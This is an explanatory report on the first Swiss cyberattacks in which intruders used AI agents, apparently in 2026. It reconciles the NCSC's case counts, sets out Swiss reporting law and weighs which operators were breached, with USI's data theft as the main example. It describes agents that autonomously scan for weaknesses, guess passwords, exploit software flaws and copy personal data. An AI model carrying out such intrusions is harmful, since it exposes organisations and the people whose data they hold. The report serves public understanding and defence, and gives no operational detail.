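# The two AI-agent breaches of Swiss critical infrastructure operators in 2026

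## What is an AI-agent attack, and who counts as a critical infrastructure operator in Switzerland?

On 24 November 2026, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the first cyberattacks in the country in which the attackers used AI agents. Its director counted five, two of which breached critical infrastructure operators. The NCSC has not named either operator.

### AI agents

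An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of steps toward a goal, using software tools and reacting to the results. In an attack, the goal is to break into someone else's computer system, and the tools are mostly ones that human intruders have used for years, such as scanners that look for machines reachable from the internet or programs that try passwords.

Suppose an intruder wants to try factory-set passwords on a few thousand login pages. A fixed script does this in an order its author set beforehand. If a page has an unusual layout, or a server starts blocking repeated attempts, the script fails or carries on uselessly, because nobody wrote instructions for that case. A person who asks a chatbot for help can adapt, but has to paste in the error message, read the advice, type the command and come back with the result. With an agent, the model reads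 the server's reply, picks the next tool and runs it, so the person doesn't have to be present.

The NCSC's 24 November notice, *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, calls the software in the Swiss cases "Agentic Offensive Frameworks". The NCSC describes these as agents that search for weaknesses, select attack tools, evaluate the results, and plan and execute the next step. Security testers run the same kind of software against their clients' systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before attackers do, so owning such a framework is not evidence of a crime.

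The NCSC wrote that the attackers worked "with the assistance of an AI agent". In this sense, an AI-agent attack is one in which an agent did some of the work. The term applies whether a person chose the target and approved every command or did little more than start the program.

The office describes what the agents achieved as a "compromise", which means unauthorised access to a computer system and does not by itself imply theft, damage or an outage.

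### The NCSC

In German the NCSC is called the Bundesamt für Cybersicherheit, or BACS, and it belongs to the Federal Department of Defence, Civil Protection and Sport. On 1 January 2024 the government turned it from a national centre into a full federal office and moved it into the defence department, according to the BACS's *Verordnung über die Cybersicherheit* (2025), the official notes on the ordinance that governs the office's work. Only the German name changed, so the two no longer match. A few federal pages in English translate the new German name instead and treat "NCSC" as obsolete, which can make one office look like two. The British body with the same initials is unrelated.

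The office warns the public, collects and analyses reports of attacks, and helps operators who ask. It has no criminal-law powers and does not supervise the organisations that report to it. Its staff may look inside an attacked operator's systems only if the operator consents. If they find signs of a crime, they may tell only their director, who may then report them to prosecutors.

These limits come from the Swiss parliament's Information Security Act (Bundesversammlung, *Bundesgesetz über die Informationssicherheit*, 2020). The Act also explains much of the silence about the two operators. The NCSC may publish information about an incident if this helps to protect others, but the information may point to the victim only if the victim agrees and the matter concerns misused identifiers or addresses, such as a company logo in a fraudulent email. Both conditions must be met, and a break-in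 of the kind reported in November hardly fits the second, so a name would have to come from the operator or someone else who knows it.

A freedom-of-information request would probably not help either, because the Bundesversammlung excluded from the federal transparency act information about third parties that the NCSC receives through reports. The exclusion does not protect bodies that are themselves subject to the act, so it matters somewhat whether a victim is, say, a federal agency or a private bank.

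### Who counts as an operator

The Act defines critical infrastructure as drinking water and energy supply, information, communication and transport infrastructure, and an open-ended category of other processes, systems and facilities essential to the economy or the well-being of the population. *Critical infrastructure cyberattacks must be reported* (2025), published on the federal portal for small businesses, kmu.admin.ch, divides critical infrastructure into nine sectors: energy, transport, food, health, finance, waste disposal, public safety, information and communication, and public authorities.

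This definition is too loose for a company to know whether it has to report an attack, so the Swiss parliament wrote a separate list of 21 kinds of organisation in Article 74b. The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, then exempted many of the smaller ones in its Cybersecurity Ordinance (*Verordnung über die Cybersicherheit*). The table groups the 21 entries and gives the main exemptions in simplified form.

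| Kind of organisation | Exempt from the duty to report |
|---|---|
| Universities and other higher-education institutions | Those with fewer than 2,000 students |
| Federal, cantonal and communal authorities, and cantonal, intercantonal and intercommunal organisations | None, apart from the defence group during certain army deployments |
| Bodies with public duties in security and rescue, drinking water, sewage or waste | None |
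| Energy supply, trading, metering and control | Electricity firms below the two higher protection levels; gas pipeline operators under 400 GWh a year; attacks on nuclear plants |
| Banks, insurers and financial market infrastructure | None |
| Hospitals and other institutions on a cantonal hospital list | None |
| Medical laboratories; makers and importers of medicines | Small firms |
| Social insurers and similar providers of benefits | None |
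| The public broadcaster SRG; news agencies of national importance | None |
| Registered postal services | Small firms |
| Railways; licensed bus, trolleybus, cable car and boat companies | Those without system tasks in the public interest |
| Civil aviation companies and the national airports | Companies outside certain EU aviation security rules |
| Rhine freight shipping and the port of Basel | None |
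| Suppliers of essential everyday goods | Small firms |
| Telecoms providers; internet domain registries and registrars | None |
| Services and infrastructure for votes and elections | None |
| Cloud services, search engines, data centres, digital security and trust services based in Switzerland | Those that do not sell to third parties |
| Makers of hardware or software that critical infrastructure uses, if it allows remote maintenance, runs control systems or serves public safety | None |

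A "small firm" here has fewer than 50 staff in the field concerned and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than CHF 10 million.

The two lists differ slightly. A village electricity works can be critical infrastructure under the broad definition and still have no duty to report. When an official uses the term "operator of critical infrastructure" without elaborating, readers can usually assume it means an organisation covered by Article 74b, but the Act does not limit the term to those organisations.

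The two breached operators could be something other than water or power utilities, because the list of critical infrastructure operators is much broader. It covers universities, including the cantonal universities, the federal institutes of technology, the universities of applied sciences and the teacher-training colleges. These are easy to overlook because none of the portal's nine sectors is called education. The list also covers cantonal authorities of any size, banks and insurers. Postal services are included if they are registered with the Postal Commission and are not small firms.

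IT service providers are harder to classify because no entry in Article 74b covers them as such. Firms that sell cloud storage, data-centre space or digital security services must report, and according to the BACS notes, security providers must do so regardless of turnover or clientele. Software makers with remote access to an operator's machines must report too. A local firm that only maintains computers for a few offices may not fall under any entry. The NCSC's *FAQ* goes further than the list, stating that a provider with critical infrastructure among its customers must report an attack on itself and may also report on behalf of a municipality it serves. The statute would presumably prevail in a dispute, but an IT contractor that follows the *FAQ* will report, and its case may then be recorded in the statistics as an attack on critical infrastructure.

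Most of the mandatory reports so far have come from organisations very different from a dam operator. According to the NCSC's *Cyberthreat level remains high* (2026), public administration sent 25% of them, IT and telecommunications companies 18%, and banks and insurers 15.7%.

An organisation with both listed and unlisted activities does not have to report an attack that affects only the unlisted ones. The duty to report depends on where an attack has its effects, so an attack on a server abroad counts if the effects reach Switzerland.

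### Which attacks an operator must report

The duty has applied since 1 April 2025. The Bundesversammlung set four triggers, any one of which is enough, and the Bundesrat made each of them more precise:

- The attack endangers the functioning of the infrastructure. This is so when staff or outsiders face system interruptions, or when the organisation can keep going only with emergency plans.
- The attack has led to the manipulation or leak of information. It suffices that unauthorised people have viewed, altered or disclosed business-relevant information, or that the organisation has had to notify a breach under data protection law.
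- The attack stayed undetected for a long time, which means that it took place more than 90 days before. Signs that it was preparation for further attacks weigh especially heavily.
- The attack involves extortion, threats or coercion against the organisation or people who work for it.

According to the BACS notes, even a short outage counts as an interruption if it keeps people from carrying out important steps in their work. The NCSC is less strict about denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops responding. Operators need not report such an attack if it hits only a secondary application, does not affect core services and gives the attacker no way further into the network.

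The duty to report does not cover failed attempts. Under the Act, a "cyber incident" is an event that has impaired the confidentiality, availability or integrity of information, or the ability to trace how someone processed it, and a "cyberattack" is a cyber incident that somebody caused on purpose. An attempt that the defences stopped has impaired nothing, so it is only a "cyber threat". If an official tally includes a failed attack on an operator, the operator reported more than it had to, the attack did some harm after all, or the NCSC heard of it in another way.

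On a strict reading of the ordinance, an operator might not have to report an intruder who gets into a machine holding nothing of business relevance and does nothing there, at least for the first 90 days. The NCSC's *Which incidents need to be reported* nevertheless lists unauthorised access through security holes among the types of reportable attack, without any condition about data, so a cautious operator would report it. A mandatory report is therefore weak evidence of harm, since it can concern a paralysed hospital or a stranger who opened one internal document.

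### Deadlines and fines

An operator has 24 hours from discovering an attack to report it, even if the intruder arrived much earlier. Few victims know much by then, so the Bundesrat allows 14 days, including weekends, to complete the report. If information is still missing after that, the NCSC asks the operator to provide it at once or confirm that it does not exist.

A complete report gives the time of the attack and of its discovery, how the attack worked, what is known about the attacker, the effects, the countermeasures, and whether the operator has filed a criminal complaint. Neither the Act nor the ordinance has a separate item for the use of AI. An operator who noticed an agent would have to mention it when describing how the attack worked, but a report could be complete without it if the operator hadn't noticed.

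The BACS's *Merkblatt zur Meldepflicht für Cyberangriffe auf kritische Infrastrukturen*, a factsheet on the duty to report cyberattacks, sets out fines of up to CHF 100,000. Operators could not be fined for failing to report during the first six months, before 1 October 2025. According to the NCSC's *Information on the reporting obligation* (2025), the Federal Council wanted to give them time to prepare.

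It is still fairly hard to get fined. The NCSC does not actively check whether operators comply. If it learns of an unreported attack, it first reminds the operator of its duty to report. If that does not work, it issues a formal decision that threatens a penalty. It can turn to the prosecutors only if the operator ignores this too, so the fine is aimed more at operators that refuse to report than at those that report late. Operators have a better reason to report, because doing so entitles them to the NCSC's technical help, though a private company gets hands-on support only if it cannot buy the equivalent on the market in time.

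### Voluntary reports

Companies outside the list and private individuals can report to the NCSC voluntarily, and anonymously if they wish. Their reports can cover things that no operator has to report, such as a failed break-in or a newly found software flaw. There is no deadline, and no fine for not reporting.

Mandatory reports should capture every serious attack that a listed organisation has discovered, but their coverage is unknown because there are no active checks. Voluntary reports come from whoever chooses to submit them, so their number depends on public attention as well as on the number of attacks. The NCSC began publishing the two separately in March 2026, in its report on the second half of 2025, so there was less than a year of separate figures before the first AI-agent cases.

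## What did the Swiss authorities disclose in November 2026?

The NCSC published a short written notice about the attacks on Tuesday 24 November. Its director, Florian Schütz, gave the first figures in an interview that the Swiss public broadcaster SRF ran on Thursday 26 November. The notice and the interview differ on whether every attack succeeded, and at least one foreign newspaper misread the interview and made the cases look much worse.

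### The notice of 24 November

Most of the notice is about AI agents in general and what companies should do about them, and only a few sentences concern the Swiss cases. The NCSC wrote that it had received its first reports of attacks using AI agents "in recent days", and that the victims were various organisations and operators of critical infrastructure "across at least two sectors". In every attack it knew of, the use of AI agents had led to a compromise of the victim's IT systems.

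The NCSC did not disclose the number of cases, the sectors, the dates of the attacks or what the intruders did once they were inside. It named two agents, ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI, as examples of tools that are accessible over the internet, but did not say that the attackers had used either of them in Switzerland. Its passage on guessed passwords and known software flaws also gives examples of what such agents do in general, and does not describe the Swiss break-ins specifically.

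The phrase "in recent days" refers to when the reports were made, so the attacks may be older. Operators that met the 24-hour reporting deadline discovered the attacks shortly before 24 November, but the intruders could have broken in weeks earlier. For organisations that reported voluntarily, the date of discovery is also unknown.

The phrase "across at least two sectors" is also slightly ambiguous, since it could describe all the victims or only the operators. The second reading is more natural because Swiss officials classify critical infrastructure by sector, and the trade publication Inside IT understood the phrase that way the next day. If that reading is right, the NCSC already knew on 24 November of at least two affected operators in different sectors.

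### The director's figures of 26 November

A day later, the technology news site The Next Web published a detailed English account of the interview, *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (Constantin, 2026). In this account, Schütz said that the NCSC had five confirmed cases, all reported in recent days. In three of them, the attackers targeted critical infrastructure operators, and they succeeded twice. Across all five cases, they got into systems four times.

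Schütz also said there had been no major outages. It was still unclear who was behind the attacks. The NCSC would not name the victims and left it to them to comment publicly. The Information Security Act allows it to do little else.

Schütz's figures show that four of the five attacks succeeded. Three of the five were on operators, and two of those succeeded, so the remaining two attacks were on other organisations and both succeeded.

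| Target | Breached | Not breached | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure operators | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Other organisations | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The November disclosures contain nothing more specific about which four of the five attacks succeeded. Schütz did not identify any individual case.

SRF's description of the other victims agrees with the subtraction. According to Constantin, SRF reported that attackers had also hacked small and medium-sized companies, which then came forward voluntarily. Cedar News' *Fünf bestätigte Fälle* (2026) contains some German sentences that are probably from the same SRF report. It is a weak source, since Cedar News is an aggregator site that used SRF's headline without crediting SRF. But it describes three affected operators, where Constantin counts three attacks on operators, so it seems that no operator was attacked twice. It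 also refers to the smaller companies in the plural, which would make five attacks on five different victims.

The German version of the notice, BACS's *Cyberangriffe mit KI-Agenten*, is also consistent with this. It uses "Unternehmen" (companies) where the English text has the vaguer "organisations". This does not show that the operators were also private companies, because the German text opens by using "Unternehmen" for all the victims and elsewhere uses it for anyone who might be attacked.

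"Other organisations" could include some of public importance. If Schütz counted as operators only those that had to report, the second row of the table would include any exempt supplier that reported voluntarily, such as a village electricity works. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the figures do not rule it out.

The table is weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed. On 25 November, before Schütz had given any numbers, Inside IT's *Cyberangriffe mit KI* (2026) reported a 100% success rate in its headline. Schütz's figures would lower that to 80%, but both percentages leave out every attack that nobody noticed or reported. A small company that keeps an intruder out may never know that anyone tried, and if it does, it has little reason to tell a federal office. The zero in the table may therefore only mean that small companies report break-ins and not failed attempts. It is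 not evidence that they are easier to break into than operators.

Three cases is a fairly large number for operators to report in a few days. The NCSC counted 145 reportable incidents of all kinds in the second half of 2025, or between five and six a week. If the pace was similar in November 2026, the AI-agent cases were a substantial share of the incidents reported at the time.

### "All" or four out of five

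On Tuesday the NCSC wrote that all the attacks it knew of had succeeded, but on Thursday its director said that one of five attacks had failed. Constantin noted that SRF's report did not explain the discrepancy.

The German BACS text reads "in allen dem BACS bekannten Cyberangriffen" ("in all cyberattacks known to the BACS"). This matches the English, so the wording is not a translation error.

The notice contains no number. Constantin writes that four successes are one fewer than it implied, which is true only if the NCSC already knew of all five cases on Tuesday. The NCSC may have known only of the four successful attacks then and learned of the failed one after the notice, on Tuesday or Wednesday.

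Cedar News posted its German sentences at 7:15 on Thursday morning, Swiss time, so SRF's report was probably online by then and Schütz had probably spoken to SRF by Wednesday. That left only a day or so for a new case, but one is still plausible because the numbers were rising quickly. Netzwoche's *KI-Agenten greifen zehn Schweizer Institutionen an* (2026) reports that by 2 December the office had confirmed attacks on ten institutions, three of them successful. The November count included four successes, so the two counts probably do not cover the same group of victims.

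A failed attack could have come to light then because the NCSC, according to its notice, was giving operators technical indicators, traces by which they can recognise attacks with these tools. An operator that searched its records for these traces might have found an attempt that its defences had stopped, and told the NCSC. This is a guess, but it would explain why the NCSC heard of an attack that the operator probably had no duty to report.

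The people who wrote the notice may instead have used the Information Security Act's narrow definition of "attack", which excludes failed attempts, while Schütz, talking to a journalist, counted the failed case as most people would. But "all cyberattacks succeeded" would then be true almost by definition, and the NCSC presented it as news. Or perhaps nobody checked the word "all" very carefully. The German notice has a few grammatical slips, including one in its first sentence, so its writers may have been in a hurry.

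The NCSC could also have changed its mind about a case. Operators have 14 days to complete a report, and some of these reports were only days old when the notice came out. An operator that at first believed someone had got into its systems may later have found that nobody had.

Nobody has confirmed any of these explanations. A late report seems the most likely, mainly because it could have happened without anyone making a mistake. Whichever is right, two breached operators is the best available figure because it comes from the later and more precise statement.

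The choice between them affects what can be inferred about the two breached operators. If the NCSC did not yet have the failed case on Tuesday, and "at least two sectors" refers to operators, then the notice covered only the two breached operators, and they belong to different sectors. If the NCSC already had the failed case, the operator that kept the attackers out could belong to one of the two sectors and both breached operators to the other.

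### Electricity, water and telecoms

The Pakistani newspaper The News International, citing SRF, reported that the attackers had hit Swiss electricity, water and telecoms companies, which it listed as "affected sectors" (*Switzerland reports five cyberattacks involving AI agents*, 2026). This is probably a misreading. If it were correct, it would be the most important information disclosed about the victims.

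Constantin, by contrast, thought SRF mentioned electricity, drinking water and telecoms suppliers to show an audience unfamiliar with the term what Switzerland counts as critical infrastructure.

The confusion could have arisen from the German wording in Cedar News. A sentence about three affected operators of critical infrastructure is followed by "Dazu gehören beispielsweise Strom- und Wasserversorger oder Telekom-Anbieter" ("These include, for example, electricity and water suppliers or telecoms providers"). Grammatically, "these" could refer to the three targeted operators or to critical infrastructure operators in general.

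The words "for example" and "or" favour the general meaning, because both are normal in a definition. A reporter who knew the three operators' industries would be unlikely to introduce them with "for example", since there would be few or no others left to mention. In a list of actual victims, one would also expect "and" rather than "or" before the telecoms providers.

It would also be strange for the NCSC to withhold the sectors on Tuesday and for SRF to reveal them in passing on Thursday. The News International itself adds that the office withheld further details about the targets, which is hard to reconcile with a list of their industries. The article is careless elsewhere too, reporting "nearly five" attacks, of which "nearly four" succeeded.

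Constantin's account and the German wording both suggest a definition, and there is no good evidence against that reading. It is not certain, because Cedar News inserted a phrase of its own between the two German sentences and may have made other changes to SRF's text.

The November disclosures neither show nor rule out that the attackers hit an electricity, water or telecoms company. Pictures have probably added to the impression that they did. The Next Web, which understood SRF's meaning correctly, illustrated its article with a photograph of the Verzasca Dam in Ticino, although Constantin does not report an attack on any dam. The usual pattern of mandatory reports would suggest that an electricity or water supplier is a less likely victim. Telecoms companies are among the more frequent reporters, but electricity and water suppliers are not among the leading groups in Swissinfo's *Almost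 one attack a day reported on critical Swiss infrastructures*, an article on the 325 reports from 2025.

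## Which operators could the two breached ones be?

The NCSC has not identified the two operators. In early December, it disclosed that a cantonal authority, an IT service provider and an educational institution had reported AI-agent attacks, which limits the candidates to these three victims. The educational institution is probably the Università della Svizzera italiana (USI) in Lugano, which made its own breach public.

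### What the NCSC will disclose

The NCSC declined to comment on the individual incidents when a Ticino newspaper asked about them on 26 November. Corriere del Ticino's *Per la prima volta ciberattacchi alle infrastrutture critiche* (2026) concluded that the organisations, sectors and cantons were unknown.

Ten days later a spokeswoman told the news agency Keystone-SDA that the office treats reports confidentially and does not comment on individual incidents or the companies concerned. She said it publishes information about an incident only if this improves protection or the victim consents. La Télé's *Cyberattaques liées à l'IA en Suisse* (2026) carries the agency's French text.

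The Information Security Act is stricter than this suggests, and a victim's consent is not enough for the NCSC to name it. In practice, a victim that wants the public to know has to make the announcement itself, as USI did. The NCSC evidently feels free to release the type of organisation. Naming only the type protects a cantonal authority's identity fairly well, because there are so many of them, but it protects an educational institution less well when one university is already in the newspapers.

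### The counts of ten and twelve

SRF published the first breakdown. A little over a week after the notice, the NCSC confirmed to the broadcaster that attackers had targeted ten institutions in four sectors and succeeded three times, according to Netzwoche. NZZ am Sonntag published newer figures on Sunday 6 December, and according to Keystone-SDA, the NCSC had by then received twelve reports of attacks on critical infrastructure.

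| Target | Attacks | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Cantonal authorities | 6 | 1 |
| IT service provider | 1 | 1 |
| Educational institution | 1 | 1 |
| Financial firms | 2 | 0 |
| **SRF's count, by 2 December** | **10** | **3** |
| Postal sector (bug bounty) | 1 | 1 |
| Not itemised | 1 | Unknown |
| **Keystone-SDA's count, 6 December** | **12** | **At least 4** |

The attack in the postal sector took place under a bug bounty programme, in which an organisation pays security researchers to report flaws in its systems, so it was not hostile. Inside IT's *KI-Agenten attackieren kritische Schweizer Infrastruktur* (2026), which carries the agency's German text, adds that the researchers were paid for this result. The NCSC still counted it as a successful attack, so the four known successes in December include three break-ins and this paid test. It is unclear why anyone reported it, though a cautious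 operator may have thought the Act's definition of a cyberattack covered even an invited one.

The agency's items add up to eleven, not twelve. The French and German versions have the same gap, so it is not a translation error. The NCSC may not have classified the twelfth report yet, or the agency may have cut a line. There may also be no twelfth victim. Keystone-SDA counted reports, while SRF counted institutions, and an institution that attackers hit twice could send two reports.

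Both versions also have a subheading about a doubling in the number of attacks, but the text under it is about the number of AI agents freely accessible on the internet, which has almost doubled since October.

### Why the successes fell from four to three

On 26 November Schütz counted four successful attacks, but less than a week later the NCSC counted three, although there were twice as many cases by then. A running total of break-ins can't go down unless someone corrects it, and the December figures look like running totals because Netzwoche puts "bereits" (already) before the figure ten and Inside IT puts "mittlerweile" (by now) before the figure twelve.

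The simplest explanation is that the December counts cover only critical infrastructure. This is an inference that the NCSC has not confirmed. Schütz's figures for operators alone were three attacks and two break-ins, so if the explanation is right, the number of break-ins rose from two to three.

On this account, the NCSC added seven attacks on operators in less than a week, and only one had succeeded. Operators have no duty to report failed attacks, so six is a lot for them to have reported, but the technical indicators the NCSC was sharing may have helped them find attempts they had missed.

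The wording of the sources mostly supports the inference. Keystone-SDA's text supports it most clearly, explicitly describing the twelve reports in both languages as concerning attacks on critical infrastructure. In the German version of the November notice, BACS also wrote of "Unternehmen sowie Betreiberinnen kritischer Infrastrukturen" (companies as well as operators of critical infrastructure), so the office was separating the two groups from the start.

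It is harder to tell whether SRF's count of ten covers only critical infrastructure operators, at least from Netzwoche's account. "Institutionen" could mean almost anyone, and the article presents the ten as a continuation of the attacks on Swiss companies that the NCSC had announced in November, so on its own the figure reads like a count of all victims. The phrase "four sectors" suggests critical infrastructure, but one of the four must be education, which is not among the nine official sectors. However, SRF's ten cases exactly match ten of Keystone-SDA's, including which attacks succeeded, and Keystone-SDA classes them all as critical infrastructure.

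Another reason to think the December list is not a full count of victims depends much less on how journalists worded the December counts. In November, the two breached victims outside critical infrastructure were small or medium-sized companies, according to Constantin. The three break-ins on the December list were at a cantonal authority, an educational institution and an IT service provider. Only the IT provider is at all likely to be such a company, so at least one of the two companies is almost certainly missing from the list.

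Alternatively, the NCSC may have withdrawn a case, perhaps because it found no AI agent on closer inspection. That could reduce the number of cases from four to three even if the December list covered every kind of victim. But one of the two small companies would then have to be the withdrawn case and the other the IT provider. Under this explanation too, the two operators would be victims on the December list, namely the cantonal authority and the educational institution.

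### Three candidates, none of them a utility

If the December list includes every operator Schütz counted in November, the two breached operators are among the cantonal authority, the IT provider and the educational institution.

This holds even if the IT provider was not one of Schütz's operators, in which case the two would be the cantonal authority and the educational institution. The provider could have been one of the small companies that came forward voluntarily, and the NCSC could have moved it to the other group later. That is quite plausible, because the law and the NCSC's guidance differ on which IT service providers have to report.

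The postal case is not a serious fourth candidate, because it first appeared in the figures of 6 December and Schütz had said in November that it was unclear who was behind the attacks. That would be an odd thing to say about researchers working under a bug bounty programme.

An electricity or water supplier is unlikely because there is none among SRF's ten, which is a stronger reason than the grammar of SRF's report. Some Swiss media gave the impression that attackers had targeted utilities. A subheading in Ticinonews' *Attacchi con l'IA, l'esperto* (2026) lists water and electricity among the targets, but the article's text refers only to critical infrastructure "such as" the kind that provides them. That is close to the agency report that Corriere del Ticino's *Svizzera, primi attacchi con l'IA ad infrastrutture critiche* (2026) had carried the same morning, which mentions power and drinking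 water only as examples of what the term means. If one of the two was a utility, the NCSC must have left it out of the figures it gave SRF a few days later.

The IT provider might have a utility among its customers, though nothing in the published accounts suggests that it does. Even if it does, a break-in at the supplier is not the same as a break-in at the utility.

The notice's phrase "at least two sectors" doesn't help to choose between the three candidates, because any two of them belong to different sectors.

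"Cantonal authority" is also a broad term. The introduction to Inside IT's article refers to six "kantonale Verwaltungen" (cantonal administrations), which could suggest that attackers hit six cantons. The body of the article uses "Behörden" (authorities), which can mean a single office, and several of the six could be in the same canton. The NCSC refused to say which authority the attackers got into, and the published breakdown doesn't indicate the canton.

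Searching the news for a cantonal office or an IT company that had a break-in in November would not help much, because public authorities and IT companies report incidents of all kinds so often that one will usually fit by chance. A match in date and type is very weak evidence unless the victim or an official says that an AI agent took part.

### The case for USI

USI stands out because it blamed AI agents itself, before the NCSC had announced any cases. In Corriere del Ticino's *L'attacco hacker all'USI?* (20 November 2026), USI's operating director, Alan Valnegri, attributed data thefts on 9 and 17 November to AI agents.

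The dates fit well. Corriere del Ticino's *L'USI vittima di un «incidente informatico»* (2026) reported USI's breach on 19 November. If USI had a duty to report and met the 24-hour deadline, the NCSC had its report by 20 November. On 24 November, the NCSC wrote that it had received its first reports "in recent days".

USI also fits legally, since it should be well above the 2,000-student threshold for the duty to report. The intruders reached a server that held job and scholarship applications, which is enough to make the attack reportable.

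The December list contains one educational institution, and attackers got into it. It is probably a university or college, since the law's list of operators covers higher education but not ordinary schools. If it is not USI, a second such institution reported a successful AI-agent attack within the same few weeks, while USI, which had described such an attack in a newspaper, is missing from the count, which would be quite a coincidence. SRF seems to have made the same connection. According to Netzwoche's summary, SRF's report on the ten institutions also covers the USI breach and includes an explanation from Valnegri.

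None of this is confirmation. USI said it had informed the competent authorities, but the newspaper does not name them, and they could be the police or a data protection office. The reporter who interviewed Valnegri wrote six days later that the organisations behind the NCSC's figures were unknown, so he evidently had no confirmation either.

The NCSC could have first filed USI's case as an ordinary break-in and recognised it as an AI-agent attack only after Schütz's interview, when USI completed its report. USI would then be the one success that the NCSC added between the two counts, and the two operators from November would be the cantonal authority and the IT provider. This is possible but not very likely, because Valnegri was talking openly about AI agents on 20 November.

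USI is therefore probably one of the two. The other is either the cantonal authority or the IT provider. The cantonal authority is perhaps slightly more likely, because the IT provider may have been among the small companies in November.

### What would refute the inference

Most of this reasoning would fail if the NCSC stated that the December figures left out some of the operators Schütz had counted in November. It would also fail if, say, a hospital or an electricity supplier announced that it was one of the two and that an AI agent had got into its systems before 26 November.

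The NCSC may also have downgraded one of the two operator break-ins to a failed attack after the operator completed its report. The November figure of two breached operators would then have been wrong. In December that operator would be counted among the targets of failed attacks, as one of the other five cantonal authorities or one of the two financial firms.

The missing twelfth report is less of a problem, because SRF's ten cases are all accounted for without it. It would matter only if it concerned an early break-in that the NCSC had kept out of the figures it gave SRF.

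USI's case is simpler to test. Another university could say it is the educational institution on the list, or USI could say when it reported to the NCSC and whether that report mentioned an AI agent.

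## What access and damage resulted?

Swiss officials have said only that the attackers got into the victims' IT systems and that there were no major outages. USI is the only victim to have described its breach publicly. Intruders reached a USI server holding the personal data of about 8,000 people and probably copied the data.

### What officials disclosed

Constantin reported Schütz as saying that there had been no major outages. This is probably reliable, even though some of the reports behind it were only days old, because staff notice an outage at once and a long one at a cantonal authority or a university would be hard to hide. But the statement covers only the five cases known on 26 November, and it doesn't rule out small interruptions. Constantin also paraphrased Schütz in English, so Schütz's own wording may have been slightly stronger or weaker. The December figures included a breakdown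 of who had been attacked, but no similar assurance about outages.

The NCSC also said it knew of no targeted attacks of this kind on individuals' e-banking so far, Netzwoche reported on 2 December. This statement covers direct attacks on private bank accounts, but not later fraud using personal data stolen from an organisation.

For the two breached operators, officials have not disclosed:

- which systems the attackers entered, which could be anything from a public web server to the machine that manages every user account
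- how long the attackers had access, and whether the victims have managed to lock them out
- whether the attackers copied, changed or deleted data, and whose data it was
- whether anyone demanded a ransom
- whether the attackers reached control systems

One reason to doubt that the attackers reached control systems is that none of the three likely victims is a utility. This is not conclusive, since a canton can operate road tunnels, and an IT provider may have remote access to its customers' machinery. The term "IT systems" in the NCSC's notice is weaker evidence. Specialists often use "IT" for office computers as opposed to control systems, but the NCSC was writing for companies of every kind and may have meant computers in general.

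### From entry to harm

The amount of harm in a compromise depends on what the intruder does once inside. Suppose an attacker guesses the password of a clerk in a cantonal office. The attack could then go through four stages:

1. Entry: The attacker can do whatever the clerk can do, such as read her email and open the files she works with. If the attacker leaves at this point, the harm is small, although the office still has to work out what happened and change its passwords.
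2. Wider privileges: The attacker finds an administrator's password, or a flaw that gives the clerk's account more rights, and uses it to log in to other machines. Nothing may be missing or broken yet, but the office can no longer trust any computer that the administrator could reach, and it may have to rebuild them.
3. Data theft: The attacker copies files to a server elsewhere. The office still has the originals, so it may not notice. Backups don't help, because the office can't get the copies back, and much of the harm falls on the people whose details are in the files.
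4. Disruption: The attacker deletes or locks files, or shuts machines down. With good backups the office can usually recover, but its services stop in the meantime. If the attacker has reached control systems, pumps or switches may stop too.

An attacker can demand a ransom after either of the last two stages, by threatening to publish stolen files or by offering to unlock files for money.

Attackers can stop at any stage or skip some. If the valuable files are on the first machine they enter, they don't need wider privileges. The words "compromise" and "successful" are correct in all these cases. The NCSC also counted the paid security test in the postal sector as a success, though the test presumably did no harm.

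Schütz's statement about outages therefore rules out only the worst form of disruption and is no evidence about data theft. A hospital case from the same weeks illustrates the difference, although nothing connects it to AI agents. Ticinonline's *Attacco informatico alle cliniche Moncucco e Santa Chiara* (2026) reported on 3 December that a hospital group in Ticino had suffered a ransomware attack, in which criminals use software to lock files and then demand money. The clinics were working normally and the systems were secure, but the theft of personal data could not be ruled out.

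Victims also tend to learn about the stages in roughly reverse order. They see an outage immediately, but may need weeks of studying system logs to find out whether someone copied files. On 26 November, Schütz could be fairly confident that there had been no major outages, even though some victims still didn't know whether they had lost data.

The NCSC should know more by now, because operators that had reported by 24 November had until about 8 December to complete their reports. The law would probably allow the NCSC to publish a statement such as "the attackers stole data in two cases", but with so few cases, slightly more detail about the harm could identify a victim.

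### The breach at USI

USI collects some types of job applications, scholarship requests and survey answers through an online form system. Intruders exploited a flaw in the software to access the data, according to the university's notice of 19 November, most of which Corriere del Ticino reproduced. The server held people's answers and the documents they had attached.

USI was still checking how sensitive the data was when it published the notice. Sensitivity probably varies a lot among the three kinds of form. A survey answer may be harmless, but people usually attach a CV and certificates to a job application, and a scholarship request often includes proof of the family's income. USI did not list the types of document on the server, so this is a guess from common practice. If it is right, the most exposed people include some with little connection to the university, such as unsuccessful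 job applicants.

Valnegri told Corriere del Ticino on 20 November that the attack had left traces on the form system and caused a fault in the service ("disservizio"), which made the university realise that something was wrong. He also said that USI's constantly updated monitoring systems had protected it until then. The newspaper described the breach as the university's first.

On this account, the fault revealed the attack, not the monitoring, and a less clumsy intruder might have stayed unnoticed for longer. The fault is the only publicly described disruption at any victim, and it seems to have been small. If USI is one of the two operators, as is likely, the fault is consistent with Schütz's statement that there were no major outages.

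USI has not said when it discovered the incident. It wrote that it ended the incident "immediately", which must mean immediately after staff noticed, because the access began on 9 November and last occurred on 17 November. Staff probably noticed on or around 17 November, in which case the intruders had been able to enter and leave for about eight days.

The university's IT staff started their incident procedures and secured the server. USI informed the authorities and the people whose data might be involved, and brought in outside specialists to help establish what had happened. It made the breach public on the afternoon of 19 November, probably about two days after discovering it. By the next day it had notified 8,000 users. It promised to strengthen its security further but did not say how.

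In the notice, USI told the people affected to be careful with unexpected emails, calls and messages and not to open suspicious links or attachments. It also told them not to give out passwords or personal information unless they were certain who was asking, and to check through the university's official channels if someone claiming to act for USI wanted documents, bank details or a payment.

This is sensible advice against fraudsters who contact the victims, but Valnegri told SRF that he considered identity theft the greatest danger, according to Netzwoche. The attackers could pose as the people affected and submit applications in their names to authorities, banks or insurers. Caution with email does little to prevent this, because the fraudster deals directly with the institution and the victim may find out only afterwards. None of the accounts reports any misuse of the data so far, but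 the danger will last for years because the victims can't change their dates of birth or employment histories.

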